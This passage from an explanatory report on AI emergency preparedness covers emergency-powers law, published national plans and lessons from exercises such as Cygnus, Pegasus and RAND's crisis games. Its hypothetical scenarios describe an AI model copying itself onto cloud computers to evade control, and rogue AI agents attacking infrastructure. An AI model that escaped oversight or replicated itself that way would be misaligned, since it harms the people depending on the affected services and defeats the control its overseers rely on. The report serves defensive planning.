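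The developer's public models are harder to restore because the developer loses money every day they are off, which gives it a reason to rush the repair. An independent body should check the repair before the ambulance service starts using the model again. Until then, the service can keep working on paper if it has enough dispatchers.

Recovery can also leave a country worse off than before. Gruetzemacher warns against a recovery that restores infrastructure but concentrates power or closes off future choices. For example, a government that took control of the cloud companies for two weeks might find reasons to keep that control.

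### Ending the emergency

Officials can end the water emergency on day 15, when tests show that the water is safe without boiling. In the loss-of-control scenario they can only wait and watch, and a saved copy could start up on day 77. They could still give up their special powers on day 16, once the companies have removed the last known copies, rather than keep them for another 60 days. The search could continue under ordinary law, with the cloud companies still required to report suspicious accounts.

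Afterwards, somebody has to find out what went wrong. Software companies often use *blameless* reviews, which look for failures without punishing the people who describe them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* recommends them for AI incidents. The engineer who noticed the unexplained transfer on day 4 would speak more freely in such a review. But a review should not protect the developer from a fine or from hospitals' claims for compensation, so investigators would need to keep it separate from decisions about those.

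### Who decides in the published plans

Researchers and officials have published several plans for AI emergencies since 2024. The table compares who would take the main decisions.

| Plan | Country | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues, 2024 | United States | Federal agencies, with a special unit to coordinate them and alert national security advisers |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience, September 2025 | Britain | Ministers, with legal powers over AI companies |
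| RAND outline, October 2025 | United States | Government institutions that officials set up beforehand |
| Gruetzemacher, 2026 | Any | Automatic rules for accidents; increasingly senior officials for hostile systems |
| Emergency guidelines for generative AI, 2025 | China | The company at first, within a state emergency system |

When Wasil and colleagues wrote their paper, AI was missing from the US National Preparedness Report, an official account of how ready the country is for disasters. They recommended a hotline with trained staff, inspectors inside AI companies, and plans with agreed triggers. In their scenario, some employees of an AI developer are alarmed but do not know whom to call. The Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force is now developing ways to report incidents, but Lee and Hedlin note that it is not a regulator and that others would have to enforce its recommendations.

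Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* explains that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined how prepared the UK is for AI security incidents. The Centre called for ministers to have emergency powers to make AI companies share information and to restrict access to their models. Of the five plans, this one deals most directly with companies' control over the means of containment.

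Gruetzemacher describes RAND's *The Case for AI Loss of Control Response Planning and an Outline to Get Started* (Boudreaux and three colleagues, 2025) as focusing on the institutions and governance a response would need. Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), puts more weight on cooperation between governments and developers. In *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), RAND also tested who would make the largest decisions, with players acting as the president's most senior security advisers.

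China applies its general emergency law to AI. The law's four phases resemble the disaster cycle, but they combine prevention with preparedness and add a separate phase for monitoring and early warning. The guidelines for generative AI follow the same phases and sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. Companies are expected to monitor their services and act quickly. In other Chinese emergencies, higher levels of government take over as severity rises, and the same would presumably happen with AI.

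China had a small test in early 2026, when many firms and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand instructions and delete emails and important data, and regulators restricted its use in state-owned firms and government agencies. They could do this without declaring an emergency because the state was dealing largely with its own offices and companies. The state would have less control over a copy on a foreign company's computers.

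The plans differ most on whether a person has to approve each step. Gruetzemacher wants automatic cut-offs for fast accidents, while the British proposal relies on ministers. Both are reasonable, depending on how fast the accident unfolds. A minister has time to consider closing a data centre when the copies double every three days, but not when they double every hour.

Automating the largest measures is much more dangerous. Gruetzemacher generally opposes automatic shutdowns of critical infrastructure because a false alarm would be catastrophic, but he suggests that protocols may be needed for going ahead with a shutdown if nobody can reach the people in charge. Such a protocol is a bad idea for electricity, because a faulty software update could also cut off communications, and the protocol would then add a power cut to an ordinary outage.

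### Emergency powers

Legislators wrote most emergency-powers laws with floods, fires and war in mind. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, many US state laws cover almost any man-made event that threatens life or property. After declaring an emergency, a governor can often suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. A governor worried about AI could use these powers after an incident to make sweeping and perhaps irreversible changes that have little to do with it.

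COVID-19 showed what happens when these limits are unclear. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless legislators extend them. Both changes came after governors had already used the powers. The Cato Institute wants legislators to settle the rules for AI before an emergency:

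- *An objective trigger.* A technical body independent of the company involved should verify what has happened, so that public anxiety or a developer's own warning is not enough.
- *Approval by the legislature.* A declaration should lapse within a short period, such as 14 days, unless legislators ratify it.
- *A fixed end date.* Each renewal should need a new vote and new evidence.
- *A list of permitted powers.* The law should say which powers apply to AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping, such as taking over property.

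These limits are sensible, and the requirement for a vote would cause little difficulty in the loss-of-control scenario. If officials declared an emergency on day 6, the 14 days would end on day 20, four days after the companies removed the last known copies. Officials could not keep their powers through the 60-day watch, because they would find no trace of the model and so would lack the new evidence required.

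The trigger is harder to meet in time, because on day 6 the developer's warning is almost the only evidence and an independent body would have to confirm it within hours. The US government's main AI testing centre has a budget of about $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Lee and Hedlin. A law could let officials close accounts for a day or two based on the developer's warning alone and require independent confirmation for anything more.

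The case for broad discretion is that legislators cannot foresee what an emergency will require. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), a book about security after the September 11 attacks, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued that judges and legislators should largely defer to the executive in an emergency because it has more information and can act faster. The argument applies well to AI. A law that allowed officials only to close accounts would fail on day 10, when the second cloud company cannot tell which accounts to close. The Cato Institute replies that its limits would not stop a governor from acting in the first hours. This is true of the vote, but a list of permitted powers would restrict the governor from the start.

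Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. The emergency must threaten serious damage, for instance to human welfare, and ministers must believe that existing laws might be too slow or too weak. On day 6 the model has harmed nobody and is doing programming jobs, so government lawyers might doubt that the Act applies. Ministers could therefore get far more power than they need, but only after the best time to use it.

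A narrower law for computing would fit the loss-of-control scenario better. It would let officials act on a confirmed escape before anyone is hurt, but only through orders about computers, accounts and records. It would compensate companies that obey and expire within weeks. It would not apply abroad, so on day 7 officials would still need someone to call in the government of the third company's country. The water scenario needs no special AI law because ordinary emergency powers already cover tankers and evacuation.

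## Testing plans through exercises and past crises

The response to the loss-of-control scenario depends on someone at a foreign cloud company answering the phone at night. Officials can test this by calling one night without warning. Other parts of an emergency plan are harder to check, and governments use several kinds of test because each reveals different faults.

### Kinds of test

| Test | What happens | What it can show | What it misses |
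|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise, or tabletop | People talk through a scenario for a few hours | Unclear roles, missing legal powers, plans that conflict | Whether anyone can do what they describe |
| Command-post exercise | Staff at their own desks receive messages as they would in an emergency | Slow communication, overloaded people | Whether crews and equipment work |
| Live exercise | Crews drive the tankers and switch off the systems | How long each job takes and what breaks | Most of the country, since it usually covers a few sites |
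| Red team | Skilled people attack the plan or system as an opponent would | Weaknesses that the planners overlooked | Anything the team does not think of |
| Outside audit | Independent reviewers read plans and budgets and interview staff | Missing plans, promises without money | Whether a complete plan would work |

In a discussion of the water scenario, the manager of a treatment works might say that her crews can run the plant by hand. A live exercise might reveal that a valve nobody has turned for ten years is stuck. A discussion is still the cheaper way to learn that the police and the engineers both expect to control the same computers.

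Britain's Cabinet Office oversees only one full national exercise a year, while the classified risk assessment contains more than 60 risks, according to the National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026). Testing each risk in turn would take more than 60 years. Recent exercises have simulated a pandemic and a national power cut, and officials rely on these exercises to test consequences that other emergencies share.

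Governments also need outsiders to check their plans. In December 2025, the Cabinet Office ran a pilot for panels of independent experts who will scrutinise its preparations for the most damaging crises.

### Designing an exercise

An exercise needs an objective that the players could fail to meet. "Improve coordination" is too vague, but observers can time an objective such as "get all three cloud companies to act within two days of the developer's call."

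Controllers then write *injects*, the messages that players receive during the exercise, such as a telephone call, a news report or a false reading. Observers take no part and record who decided what, and when. Afterwards, the organisers list the corrections, each with an owner, a date and a way to check it.

This is an illustrative exercise for the loss-of-control scenario. About 25 people take part from the developer, the cloud companies, the ambulance service, a hospital and the government departments involved. Play begins on day 6, when the developer calls the government and the model is running on about 32 computers. Each hour of play represents a day.

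| Time | Inject | What observers record |
|---|---|---|
| 9 a.m. | The developer calls the technology department | Who takes charge, and when the first cloud company hears |
| 10 a.m. | The ambulance service loses the AI model that sorts its calls | Whether anyone had warned it |
| 11 a.m. | A cloud company reports that it has found no copies, but its search tool runs on the escaped model | Whether anyone asks which tool it used |
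| 12 noon | The second company offers to switch off a whole data centre | Who decides, and whether they call the hospitals first |
| 2 p.m. | A website claims that the model has attacked a water company | Whether officials check before acting |
| 3 p.m. | The third company's switchboard says that the legal team is back on Monday | Whom the players try next |

Controllers calculate the number of affected computers from the players' decisions, so the number grows if players delay. If nobody contains anything, it rises from 32 at nine o'clock to about 200 by five.

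The players should not know whether the model copied itself because of a bug or to avoid control, since Gruetzemacher recommends different responses to the two. In some runs, the unexplained transfer should turn out to be an engineer's backup, so that officials also practise holding back.

The list of corrections might look like this:

| Problem | Correction | Owner | Due | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
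| Nobody has a night number for the third company | Agree on a contact and a deputy | Technology department's duty manager | 4 weeks | Unannounced call at 2 a.m. |
| The second company cannot find the copies | Build a way to search for them | The company's head of security | 6 months | A red team hides a harmless program on rented computers |
| The ambulance service has 10 dispatchers and needs 17 to work on paper | Put seven trained staff on call | The service's operations director | 3 months | Switch the AI model off for an hour |

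### Exercise Cygnus and what followed

In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. The scenario began in the pandemic's seventh week, with up to half the population affected and between 200,000 and 400,000 people expected to die. The official report concluded that Britain's plans and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It listed 22 detailed lessons, including doubts about whether care homes could support the patients hospitals planned to send them.

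Hallett (2024), who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, found in *Module 1*, its first report, that nobody mentioned the main conclusion of Cygnus when a ministerial committee discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017. Officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, but its work plan left out three subjects the committee had raised: keeping non-essential workers at home, preparing for different kinds of pandemic, and stronger measures to stop transmission.

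By August 2017 a senior official was warning that the health department had not committed enough resources. The deadline slipped from early 2018 to early 2019, and the board then went a year without meeting. It met again in November 2019 to discuss its own revival, and then on 23 January 2020, the day Wuhan went into lockdown, but the ministerial committee never met again.

Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him. The exercise had exposed the gaps, but the follow-up made it look as though somebody was closing them.

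Eight months before Cygnus, Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus disease. Participants discussed quarantine and asked for a briefing on South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people the year before. Nobody took responsibility for the 12 actions that resulted, and the health department never completed the briefing or the quarantine plan. The Local Government Association, which represents England's councils, did not learn of the exercise until 2022.

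Hallett concluded that officials had come to treat exercises and their reports as ends in themselves. Few people asked "what if" questions. Exercise Alice covered a dangerous coronavirus on a small scale and Exercise Cygnus covered influenza on a large scale, but nobody combined the two and asked how to stop a new disease that could cause a pandemic. Only 8 of the 42 local resilience forums, the partnerships that handle emergencies in each area, took part in Cygnus.

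Some of the work proved useful. The board had commissioned draft legislation for an influenza pandemic, and officials drew on it when they wrote the Coronavirus Act in March 2020. But a few lawyers could draft legislation, while testing laboratories and care-home places needed money and years of work.

The Covid Inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. It also recommended that governments publish the findings within three months and an action plan within six.

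Exercise Pegasus, with thousands of participants, was the largest pandemic exercise in British history. It ran on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025), and the three days covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of a new enterovirus. Unlike Cygnus, it therefore let players practise the early weeks of an outbreak. Beforehand, 17 local forums took part in a tabletop exercise, and their feedback helped officials design the scenario. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reports that the forums complained of inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources.

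The main change so far is a new strategy document. The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, published in March 2026, drew on early findings from Pegasus and replaced an influenza strategy from 2011. It sets out improvements to make by 2030 and is explicitly not a plan for responding to a pandemic.

The full findings are due in winter 2026, more than a year after the last of the three days. The inquiry had good reason to set a limit of three months, because local officials could have used the findings on the first three phases at once. That reason holds even though the government could say that the exercise was not over, since it had planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026.

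### An audit of planning for solar storms

Solar storms are disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field caused by eruptions on the sun. The largest on record, in 1859, affected the telegraph. A similar storm today could disrupt air travel for weeks, cause local power cuts and interfere with satellite navigation. Solar storms resemble an AI emergency in that private companies would have to take costly precautions based on an uncertain warning. Forecasters can see a storm coming up to four days ahead but can judge its strength accurately only about half an hour before it arrives.

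The National Audit Office found that most of the planning was missing. In 2023 the energy department asked for summaries of response plans in 14 sectors and received six. Only the aviation summary described specific planning for solar storms, though the electricity industry also had plans. The other five relied on generic plans or plans for power cuts, and the auditors saw no evidence that departments using generic plans had checked whether those plans would work.

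All-hazards planning saves effort only if somebody checks that the general plan fits each hazard. Ordinary storms and solar storms can both cut off electricity, for example. But a plan that sends repair crews to the affected regions in advance would not work for a solar storm, because forecasters can't say days ahead which regions it will hit, as they can for an ordinary storm.

The energy department ran three discussion exercises in 2024. Participants in one discovered that nobody had arranged to tell the local forums about a severe solar storm. A simulation with industry was to follow, but officials put it on hold in December because departments had not written their plans or filled the gaps already identified. The decision was defensible, since a simulation would mostly have confirmed known problems, but it also removed a deadline that might have made departments write the plans.

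Real storms in May 2024 and November 2025 tested the forecasters and the officials who coordinate the response, and the two groups worked well together. But both storms were too mild to force ministers to make hard choices, such as whether to close British airspace. Under the current framework, the government's crisis committee would probably meet only after the time for precautions had passed. Companies may also wait until they see damage, because acting early is expensive.

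The auditors did not examine local arrangements or judge whether the country was ready overall. An audit like this can show that a plan is missing, but not whether the electricity industry's plan would keep the power on. Even so, a similar audit for AI would be cheap. An auditor could ask each department how its services would cope if a widely used AI model stopped working for a week, and count how many reply.

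### The Year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits. In 2000, such a program might have calculated the age of someone born in 1965 as 00 minus 65, or minus 65 years. Companies and governments spent years finding and repairing these faults. One widely quoted estimate put the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion. Little went wrong when the date arrived, though a ground system for American spy satellites failed for a few days, and a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

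One interpretation is that the Y2K repairs worked. Engineers had set the clocks forward on test systems and watched programs fail, so they knew the faults were real. The Sheffield case suggests that such failures would have been more common without the repairs.

On the other reading, much of the money was wasted. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that countries and organisations that did little also had few problems, and that many could have waited and fixed faults as they appeared. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that firms elsewhere had already fixed.

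Both readings are probably right about different systems. A bank or a power company could not safely wait for a failure, while a school could have lived with a wrong date on its reports. It is hard to be more precise because few organisations recorded how serious each fault would have been. If a bank had tested 2,000 programs and recorded that 12 would have stopped payments, rather than only that every program was "compliant", it could have shown what the work was worth.

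AI planners will face the same argument after every quiet year, so they should keep such records from the start. Their job is also harder than that of the Year 2000 engineers, who knew what the fault was and when it would occur, and could rehearse it by setting a computer's clock forward.

### AI crisis games

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which players act as governments and technology companies competing to develop advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), written by the game's facilitators, draws on 43 games played over four years. Races between players tended to destabilize the simulated world, and players often reached international agreements that proved fragile.

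These patterns are weak evidence about what real governments would do. Players can propose almost any action, and the facilitators decide what happens next. The facilitators also helped design the game and wrote the paper, and they acknowledge pushing the stories in particular directions. The game is better suited to teaching officials how one choice leads to another than to predicting events.

RAND's exercises more closely resemble a real emergency. Starting in spring 2025, Smith and colleagues ran the same two-hour scenario four times, with 50 players acting as presidential advisers. Seven were current or former senior officials, ten were other current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The second half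 is set a week later, when the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading worldwide.

The players' choices depended mainly on whom they blamed. If they thought China was responsible, they wanted to deter it from acting in places such as the Taiwan Strait, but if they thought the cause was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. A government could hardly do both at once, so they looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also doubted that the government could shut down selected systems without shutting down far more.

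The result about blame is useful because officials in a real attack would probably have to act before they knew the cause. But the players had no preparation and no agreed plan, so the exercise showed what they wished they had but could not test whether anything worked. By the second half, the agents had spread so widely that many players thought an effective response might be almost impossible. The loss-of-control scenario begins much earlier, when a few phone calls could still make a difference.

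The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first AI exercise with private companies on 13 June 2024. *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024), a notice from the water utilities' information-sharing group WaterISAC, reports that more than 50 AI experts spent four hours on a simulated cyber incident involving an AI system, practising how companies and agencies would share information. SecurityWeek reported that CISA planned to turn the lessons into a guide and test it in a second exercise. CISA did both, publishing the guide in January 2025, which makes this one of the few AI exercises with a visible result. The guide is voluntary and mainly covers attacks on AI systems, so it would be little help to an official dealing with an escaped model.

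The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a game that begins with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI developer. Players in government roles must then also deal with signs of foreign interference. Their information is closer to what officials would have on day 6.

No government appears to have published the results of a loss-of-control exercise held in 2026. The year's most revealing tests of crisis plans were real incidents. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal, for example, was delayed because it went to a Services Australia inbox that nobody was watching. A test email sent one weekend would have exposed the problem at no cost.

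Britain could do better in 2027, when ministers and hundreds of officials will take part in Albiston Shadow, which Defence Online describes as the country's largest home defence exercise in decades. It will simulate hybrid attacks, which can combine sabotage, cyberattacks and false information. Adding an AI system that nobody admits to controlling would require few extra resources and would force players to work out whether they were under attack.

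### Do exercises improve real responses?

Evidence that exercises improve the response to real emergencies is thin. Elena Skryabina and colleagues reviewed studies of health emergency exercises in 2017 and found that most measured what participants had learned or how confident they felt, while few followed participants into a real emergency. Comparing organisations is also difficult, because those that hold frequent exercises may be better run in other ways.

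In December 2019, South Korean disease specialists held a tabletop exercise about a family who came back from China with an unidentified pneumonia. They worked out how to test for an unknown coronavirus, and used that work when COVID-19 reached the country the following month. The exercise doesn't fully explain South Korea's success with testing, because the country had also built up its laboratories after its MERS outbreak.

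A year before the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, the emergency services took part in a terrorism exercise called Winchester Accord. The police officer coordinating the response had too much to do and failed to keep the other services informed. The police had not fixed this problem by the night of the bombing, and it happened again.

A better study would be easy to run. A health ministry could pick half of its ambulance control rooms at random and have them practise working without their AI system. Six months later, it could switch the system off in every control room for an hour and compare how quickly staff in the two groups answered calls, to see whether the practice had helped.

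Exercises can also mislead the people who run them. Players who have seen a script before may do well only because they remember it. AI scripts also go out of date quickly, since a scenario written around last year's models may leave out what this year's can do. Organisers should therefore change the cause, the timing and at least one important fact each time.

Most exercises take place on a date everyone knows, during office hours, with the best people on duty, but the loss-of-control scenario starts on a Friday night. An unannounced call to a duty officer can test the response outside planned conditions without doing harm. Larger surprise tests are more disruptive, and nobody should shut down a data centre without warning when a working hospital depends on it.

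The most serious mistake is to fund an exercise but not the work of fixing the problems it reveals. In July 2004, American officials rehearsed their response to a hurricane flooding New Orleans. FEMA called off a follow-up workshop because it could not find the travel money, and Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months after the exercise. A government planning an AI exercise should set aside money for corrections before it starts, while the ministers who must approve the spending are still keen to take part.
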